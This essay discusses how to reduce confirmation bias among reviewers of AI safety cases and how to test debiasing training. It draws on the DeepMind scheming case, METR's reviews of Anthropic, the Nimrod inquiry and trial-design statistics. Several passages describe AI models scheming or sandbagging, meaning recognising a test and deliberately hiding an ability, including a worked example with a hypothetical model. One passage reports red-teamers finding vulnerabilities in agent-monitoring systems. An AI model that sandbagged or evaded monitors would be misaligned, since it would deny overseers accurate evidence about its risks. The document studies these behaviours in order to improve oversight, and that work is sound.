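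The description is also imprecise, because Barrett and colleagues do not count how many concerns appeared early. The team compared its own notes with its own conclusions. Writing the doubts down at the time was a sensible protection against hindsight bias, but someone who knows what the team later found can still read too much into a vague early doubt.

The link with experience is based on six people, and no figures support it. It agrees with the Brazilian trial, in which doctors who had studied particular diseases were harder to mislead. But experienced reviewers may simply be more willing to write down a doubt. No published trial has tested debiasing training on such reviewers, and the DeepMind review doesn't make up for this because its preparation covered safety cases, not bias.

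Pooling notes may have done a lot of the work. Suppose each reader has a 30% chance of noticing a given flaw, independently of the others. Six readers together would then notice it

1 − 0.7⁶ ≈ 88%

of the time. If a company had only one reader, a workshop that raised her chance to 40% would help less than a second, untrained reader, who would raise the pair's chance to 51%. Real readers miss many of the same things, so the true benefit of adding people would be smaller, especially if they all have the same background.

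The structured phase also had a drawback. When the team reread its first notes at the end, it found four significant points it had never followed up. One was that the case treated scheming as an ability a model either has or lacks, when a model could have it in part. Another was that DeepMind called its argument an inability argument but relied partly on human oversight, which belongs in a control argument. The team might have developed these points with more time. Other teams could do the same final check in an afternoon.

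However, some of the best findings could hardly have come from a first impression. Reviewers had to compare eleven tests to see that nine were nearly the same, and read the papers that DeepMind cited for an "expert consensus" to find that they supported a weaker claim.

### Judging alone, then arguing that the system is unsafe

Barrett and colleagues recommend two habits for countering bias. The first is for reviewers to judge the weight of the evidence, the remaining risk and the weakest parts of the argument independently, before they discuss the case or read the developer's assessment. The reasoning is the same as for collecting independent ratings from a panel.

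It is difficult for reviewers to be completely independent of the case they are reviewing. The team read DeepMind's full case before doing its own analysis of how things could go wrong, so the way DeepMind divided up the problem may have influenced that analysis. To avoid this, a company would have to give reviewers a description of the system before showing them the argument.

The second habit is to try to show that the system is not safe to deploy. Barrett and colleagues take this from *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2012 book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, and call it a powerful technique against the confirmation bias of a safety case's creators. It makes considering the opposite part of the reviewer's assigned task, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember to do it.

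The risk is that the reviewer becomes biased in the other direction. Bloomfield and Rushby warn against excessive conservatism that ends in "the rejection of good systems". The DeepMind review covered only one case and found it inadequate, so it cannot show whether the reviewers avoided this bias. They judged the case by the standards for a release decision, though they said they didn't know whether it had supported one. They also argue that tests of a model's behaviour can never, on their own, provide enough assurance where severe harm is possible. They may well be right, but a reviewer who holds that view would reject every inability argument built only on such tests, including one for a harmless model.

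One solution is to separate the advocate from the judge. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a different team could write the counter-case and someone else could decide between the two. They note that the sides have unequal tasks, since one strong defeater can defeat a safety case, while its defenders have to answer every defeater.

Critics can also attack the system itself. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, with a colleague from Redwood Research. Bias is less of a problem in an attack than in a reading of the safety case, because other people can check whether the attack works.

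### A safety case for an aircraft that was "safe anyway"

People in older industries have argued about confirmation bias in safety cases for years, and the best-known example is the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's recently completed safety case had missed the key dangers. Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, so the people involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" and treated the safety case as paperwork. The outside company acting as independent adviser endorsed the work when it should not have.

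Leveson argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation that the format encourages confirmation bias, because engineers asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wanted them to try to show how it could be unsafe, as they do in hazard analysis.

Defenders reply that the Nimrod safety case was a bad example of a sound idea. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, focus them on the real dangers, and call them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that some people consider confirmation bias endemic in safety cases, but say that safety cases have served traditional safety-critical systems well. To address Leveson's worry, they would make the search for defeaters part of the safety case, so that it starts while engineers are still building the system. They also consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that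 outside review is usually occasional and mostly happens late in the process.

Neither side has a controlled comparison. Nimrod was a single accident, and people remember it because the safety case failed. A company that replaced safety cases with a list of rules could become complacent about the rules instead. But the inquiry does show that an independent adviser doesn't guarantee a sound safety case. It also blamed cost-cutting and reorganisation at the Ministry of Defence, which an hour of training in confirmation bias would not have changed.

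AI developers can use their own version of "safe anyway". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its case partly by claiming that experience with the company's earlier models makes a certain kind of hidden misalignment (having goals the developer did not intend) unlikely in its newer ones. A good record is evidence, and Anthropic offers it alongside several other arguments. A reviewer should still ask whether the earlier models would have revealed the problem if they had had it, since thirty years of flying did not reveal the problem with the Nimrod.

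### How METR reviews Anthropic's reports

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Unlike in the DeepMind review, METR often had confidential material, and Anthropic had some say over what METR published. For the first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without its redactions, so METR could see the material withheld from the public.

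METR's most useful habit is to judge the conclusion and the argument separately. In its May 2026 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research, but did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported this. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, and METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

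Reviewers who already accept a conclusion are likely to be lenient about the argument for it. A form on which they answer "Is the claim true?" and "Does this document show it?" separately would make that leniency easier to spot. It would also have helped readers of the Nimrod safety case, who were sure the aircraft was safe and hardly considered whether the document showed it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) makes a similar distinction. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reviewer who asked only whether the models were dangerous could have missed that possibility.

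METR also keeps a record of what changes after the developer responds. In March 2026 it reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by the model Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR (2026), both reviews include an appendix on METR's process and the differences between the reviews. In May it again published an original and an updated review, and recommended that people read the original. This record lets outsiders see whether a reviewer softened her view under pressure, though it doesn't prevent her from doing so.

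*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came in October and was the lightest of the five reviews. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company and kept all their conclusions.

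METR's reviews show that careful reviewers can disagree with a developer about its argument while agreeing about the danger. Like the DeepMind review, they are not evidence for or against debiasing training.

### What a workshop cannot repair

The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case lacked information that better judgement would not have given them. DeepMind did not specify in the published case whether "the model" included the tools and software around it. It said the argument covered internal deployment, but not whether that meant deployment within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers filled some of these gaps with their own assumptions, which took time. Barrett and colleagues say that if they had been in close contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the case early and asked for what was missing.

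One round of comments took four person-months, without a reply from the developer or a second round. Barrett and colleagues expect companies under commercial pressure to want something much quicker, and leave open whether that is possible. A trained reviewer with three days may well find less than an untrained one with three months. The case can also become outdated during the review. An inability argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and developers are working to add some of them, such as planning and situational awareness, because they make a model more useful.

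Training also does not remove limits on what reviewers can publish, such as the redactions in METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help rival developers, which is a legitimate reason. METR was free to say when a finding depended on redacted material, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

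Reviewers' dependence on the developer is harder to see. Anthropic says that evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess. But the developer usually decides which documents reviewers see and on what terms, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be agreeable. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the independence of outside evaluators and the state of their science.

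The second of these may be more serious. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies rarely make standardised claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. She writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a model may do well on an alignment test only because training taught it to do well on that test. People therefore haven't yet agreed on the standard that a workshop could teach reviewers to apply fairly.

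Finally, a model may recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues criticise DeepMind for offering no argument that rules this out. Anthropic's August report lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

For Heron, suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous model would recognise the test and hide its ability, and that otherwise it would score low 10% of the time. The probability of a low score from a dangerous model is then

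0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

A reviewer who starts out 80% sure that Heron is harmless should be about 87% sure after seeing the 12%, rather than the 97% she would reach if sandbagging were impossible. Her conclusion depends on the first 50%, which she can't work out by examining her own thinking. She needs researchers who can find out what the model does when it doesn't suspect a test.

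## How to test a workshop on safety case reviewers

A company could test a debiasing workshop on its safety case reviewers by copying and improving a trial run at the BMJ, a medical journal. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned about 600 of the journal's reviewers to a one-day workshop, a self-taught package or no training. They took three published papers, hid who had written them, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. Reviewers read the first paper before the training, the second paper two or three months after it, and the third about six months after that.

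On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors, those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, and those with the self-taught package found 3.14. On the third paper, the averages were 2.71, 3.18 and 3.37. The workshop group's lead over the untrained group shrank from 0.83 errors to 0.47 and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which covers ten trials, gives averages of 3.25 errors with training and 2.7 without. But those figures come from a single trial of 418 reviewers, apparently this one, so they are not independent support.

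Every paper in the BMJ trial was bad enough to deserve rejection, and this weakness matters a great deal for safety reviewers. On the second paper, 84% of the workshop group and 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, compared with 76% of untrained reviewers. Rejection was correct, but reviewers who had simply become harsher would also have recommended it. Schroter and colleagues also suspect that some reviewers stopped looking for errors once they had found enough to reject a paper.

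### A trial step by step

A better trial could use 40 safety cases, ten for each of four tests. Each case would be a page or two long and contain about ten steps. Of the 100 steps in a test, perhaps 20 would have a planted flaw and the rest would be sound. Some cases should have no flaws, because a reviewer who knows that every case has one will keep looking until she finds something.

The writers could vary the flaws they plant by using *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), which sorts defeaters from published safety arguments into seven broad categories. The trainer should not see the cases, or the workshop may prepare reviewers for those specific cases. Before the trial, outside experts should look for flaws in the steps meant to be sound, and the writers should replace any step in which the experts find one.

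The organisers then divide the reviewers at random into two waves.

| Time | First wave | Second wave |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Ten cases | Ten cases |
| Training day | Debiasing workshop | Session of equal length on clear writing |
| One week later | Ten cases | Ten cases |
| Three months later | Ten cases | Ten cases |
| Six months later | Ten cases | Ten cases |
| After the last test | Nothing more | Debiasing workshop |

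Staggering the training dates should make a company more likely to agree to the trial, because everyone eventually gets the training. Sellier and colleagues also compared people who trained at different times, but their students chose their own dates, whereas reviewers in this trial would be randomly assigned theirs.

Training a new team every month would be a poor way to find out how long the gains last. All the teams would reach their first month after training during the trial, but only the earliest would reach their sixth. In *Factors affecting power in stepped wedge trials when the treatment effect varies*, Kenny, Voldal and colleagues (2025) calculated that one design with six waves would need about 100 people per site in each period to measure the effect in the first period after training, and nearly 800 to measure it in the sixth. The usual analysis of such trials also assumes that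 an effect starts at once and stays constant, and *Analysis of Stepped-Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials when treatment effects vary* (2024) warns that this can produce severely misleading estimates when the effect changes over time. Training the teams in two waves instead leaves an untrained group at every test.

The tests should arrive without notice and without any mention of bias. A manager could send out a two-page fragment of a safety case as an ordinary request for a second opinion, because reviewers would recognize a hundred-page case for an unknown model as a test. Reviewers would agree at the start that some requests that year would be tests, and would learn which ones only at the end. The BMJ's reviewers knew which papers belonged to the study. Some found the original articles, and either assumed that the papers must be good or looked harder for errors.

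Reviewers should also get the sets of cases in different orders. The BMJ's untrained reviewers found more errors in the third paper than in the second, but everybody read the papers in the same order, so the third paper may just have been easier and the reviewers may not have improved at all.

Finally, two graders would score each review without knowing who wrote it or whether that person had taken the workshop. Before grading, someone should replace any workshop jargon, such as "disconfirming evidence", that would reveal who had been trained. The graders should mainly check which planted flaws the reviewer found, because they are more likely to agree on that than on a review's overall quality. In the BMJ trial, agreement between graders was 0.91 for counting planted errors but only 0.65 for judging overall quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

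Grading the quality of a reviewer's objections is harder still. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analysed the marks that two safety experts gave to 171 AI-written defeaters about a car's cruise control and the system that protects the particle collider at CERN. The experts' agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, depending on the system and the part of the defeater being marked. Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The lowest figure understates their agreement, because both experts gave most defeaters top marks on that part, and kappa can be low when marks vary so little. Even so, a trial that relied on marks like these could easily miss a real improvement.

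### Better judgement or more suspicion

If the first wave of reviewers does better on a test of confirmation bias after the workshop, that won't show the company that its reviews have improved, because people can often do well on such tests by looking for reasons to disagree. Counting the flaws that reviewers find has the same problem, since a reviewer who objects to every step will flag every flaw.

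Psychologists solve this by measuring two things. The hit rate is the share of flawed steps that a reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that she flags. Her discrimination, or ability to tell the two apart, is written d′ (which is not the effect size d):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who flags sound steps at the same rate as flawed ones has a d′ of 0, however many flaws she finds.

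Suppose that reviewers flag 50% of the flaws and 20% of the sound steps before the workshop, and 70% and 40% after it:

before: d′ = 0 − (−0.842) ≈ 0.84

after: d′ = 0.524 − (−0.253) ≈ 0.78

After the workshop, the reviewers find more flaws but are no better at telling flaws from sound steps. Out of 20 flaws and 80 sound steps, they flagged 10 flaws and 16 sound steps before the workshop, and 14 flaws and 32 sound steps after it. If they had only become more willing to object, with no change in their ability to tell flaws from sound steps, they would have found about 72% of the flaws by the time they flagged 40% of the sound steps. That is slightly more than the 70% they found after the workshop.

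Reviewers raise four extra false alarms for each extra flaw they find. A company might still welcome this result if a missed flaw could lead to a disaster, but it could probably get the same result without the workshop by telling reviewers to object more often.

The sound steps show whether the workshop has only made reviewers more suspicious, as the two sound arguments did for students in the study of critical thinking classes. Bishop and colleagues added those arguments because their earlier study couldn't rule out that students had merely become more sceptical. After the course, trained students' ratings of the flawed arguments fell by 1.6 to 4.0 points on the four rules where they improved, but their ratings of the sound arguments fell by only about 0.2. If the course had only taught suspicion, both ratings should have fallen by similar amounts.

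Research on a game called Bad News shows how easily a training programme can look better than it is. Players learn about misinformation by spreading it, and early studies found that they trusted false headlines less afterwards. Four teams of students repeated one of these experiments with more true posts in the test. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the game reduced belief in true posts about as much as in false ones.

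A study of 1,002 people in India appeared to show that playing the Bad News game improved discrimination between true and fake news, with an effect size of 0.45. However, everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set after it, and the second set may have been easier. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) reversed the order of the sets for about half of its 150 Indian participants and found almost no gain (0.04), although this study was much smaller.

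Other researchers are more positive about this kind of training. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that games and videos helped people tell true headlines from false ones without making them more suspicious in general. Because the experiments included true headlines, researchers can check whether people became more discerning or only more suspicious. The BMJ trial included no sound papers, so it can't settle that question about its reviewers.

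### How many reviewers the trial needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, while accepting a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formulas. For a yes-or-no decision that a share p₁ of untrained people and p₂ of trained people get wrong, each group needs

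n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. In the car-racing case, 72.2% of untrained and 58.8% of trained students made the wrong choice. To detect a difference of that size, the trial would need

n = 7.85 × (0.201 + 0.242) / 0.134² ≈ 194 people per group

For a test score, the number of people needed in each group is n = 2 × 7.85 / g², where g is the effect size. Detecting the average effect of classroom training in the meta-analysis, g = 0.26, would take about 232 people per group.

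These figures assume that each person's result is independent of everyone else's. If a company trains whole teams, it has to allow for the fact that team-mates talk to each other and pick up the same habits. The usual correction multiplies the number of people by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the size of the team and ρ is the correlation between its members' results. For teams of six with a correlation of 0.2, that is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. The trial would then need 388 people per group, or about 65 teams. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most such correlations are between 0 and 0.2, so this example is at the pessimistic end. With a correlation of 0.05, about 41 teams per group would be enough.

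Even 41 is far too many. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six members each. At that size, 130 teams would require 780 people, which may well be more than the number who review safety cases for advanced AI models worldwide.

Short cases make the trial more practical, because one decision says little about a person but the average of ten says much more. *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency* gives a formula for how much the average of m results varies. It implies that the number of people needed falls to this share of the original:

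[1 + (m − 1) × ρ] / m

This time, m is the number of cases per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different cases. If that correlation is 0.2, giving each person ten cases would reduce the requirement from 194 people per group to about 54. Twenty cases would reduce it only to about 47, and it would never fall below 39, because adding cases doesn't average out real differences in skill between reviewers.

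Extra cases help most when a person's results vary a lot from one case to the next. *Power Contours* reports such variation in all the psychology and neuroscience tasks it examined, but nobody knows whether it occurs in safety reviews.

Giving each reviewer more cases helps less if the company trains whole teams. Suppose the correlation of 0.2 between team-mates comes from lasting team habits, and each reviewer's results correlate at 0.3 from case to case. With ten cases per reviewer, the trial would still need about 45 teams per group, down from 65. It would be better to recruit individuals from many organisations, randomise them individually and have them work alone. Experienced reviewers from aviation or nuclear power could help fill the sample, though the results might not fully apply to AI.

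A trial with 54 people per group, plus some extra to replace dropouts, looks feasible for several laboratories and evaluators working together. It would be big enough to detect the initial gain but probably not what remains of it later. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so if half the gain has gone after six months, detecting the rest would take about four times as many people. The trial could therefore find a clear benefit after one week and an uncertain one after six months, and the company should not take the uncertain result as proof that the benefit has vanished.

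Short cases also leave out part of a reviewer's job. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found some of its faults only by comparing many tests, which nobody could do in a two-page fragment. The last test of the workshop's reviewers should include at least one long case, even if there are too few long cases to support firm conclusions.

### When the experts disagree

A trial needs correct answers to score reviewers against, and real safety cases don't have them. Expert judgments are an imperfect substitute because AI safety experts often disagree. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked researchers to judge AI-written proposals for safety research. They turned the results into a test of 92 pairs, in which the task is to choose the proposal that an expert preferred. They estimate that other experienced researchers would match those choices 77% of the time.

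That figure comes from the easier comparisons. Ten researchers took part, and four of them rated each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Their first judgements agreed with those of other researchers 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all judgements. It reached 68% only when the expert felt strongly confident after discussion. It rose to 77% when Baig and colleagues also dropped every pair whose scores were less than two points apart on a five-point scale.

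Judging which research idea is more promising is not the same as judging whether a safety argument holds, and experts may agree more about the second. But if they don't, the disagreement will hide part of any gain. Suppose each expert is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. On a question with two possible answers, two experts agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each expert is right about 87% of the time. If one of them supplies the answer key, some of the reviewers' improvements will be marked as errors, and the measured gain will be the true gain multiplied by (2a − 1), where a is the expert's accuracy.

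| Agreement between experts | Each expert is right | A true gain of 10 points looks like | People needed, compared with a perfect key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 2.4 points | About 17 times as many |
| 68% | 80% | 6.0 points | About 2.8 times as many |
| 77% | 87% | 7.3 points | About 1.9 times as many |

The calculation is optimistic, because experts' mistakes are probably not independent. If the experts who wrote the key had all read Heron's 12% first, they might all be anchored on it and agree for that reason. A reviewer who had learned in the workshop to resist the anchor would then disagree with the key, and her improvement would count as a mistake.

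### Other sources of right answers

Planted flaws avoid most of this problem because the writers know where they put them. But the writers can plant only the kinds of flaw they already know about, and a clumsy insertion may be easier to spot than a real mistake. A step counted as sound may also have a flaw that nobody planted. If several reviewers object to such a step, a panel that doesn't know who they are should recheck it, and the organisers should drop the step from everyone's score if the objection has merit.

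Another option is to wait and see which approved models cause harm. This would measure real safety, but it would be very slow. If one approved model in fifty caused a visible incident, a team that approved ten a year would wait five years, on average, for its first incident. Incidents also reveal only mistaken approvals, because a safe model that reviewers block is never deployed and so can't provide evidence that blocking it was a mistake.

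Forecasts give faster answers. A reviewer could estimate the probability that Heron will solve more than 40% of its tasks after experts have spent two weeks improving its prompts and tools, and the organisers could then find out. They would score her answer by the Brier rule from the forecasting tournaments, in a simpler form that gives half the tournament figure:

(p − o)²

where p is her probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. As before, lower is better.

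The rule rewards honesty. If the true probability is q, her expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

She can't change the first part, but the second is smallest when p = q, so the score penalises too much suspicion as well as too little. If one model in five passes the threshold, a reviewer who says 20% every time will average 0.16, while one who always says 40% or always says 0% will average 0.20. To average below 0.16, a reviewer has to give higher probabilities to the models that go on to pass the threshold than to the others, so a workshop that only made people more suspicious couldn't produce such a score.

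Forecasts work only for questions that can be settled within a few months, which excludes the biggest one, whether a model will cause serious harm. The answers to smaller questions can also be misleading. If Heron recognises the second test too and hides its ability again, a reviewer who rightly suspected it was dangerous will score worse than one who trusted the 12%.
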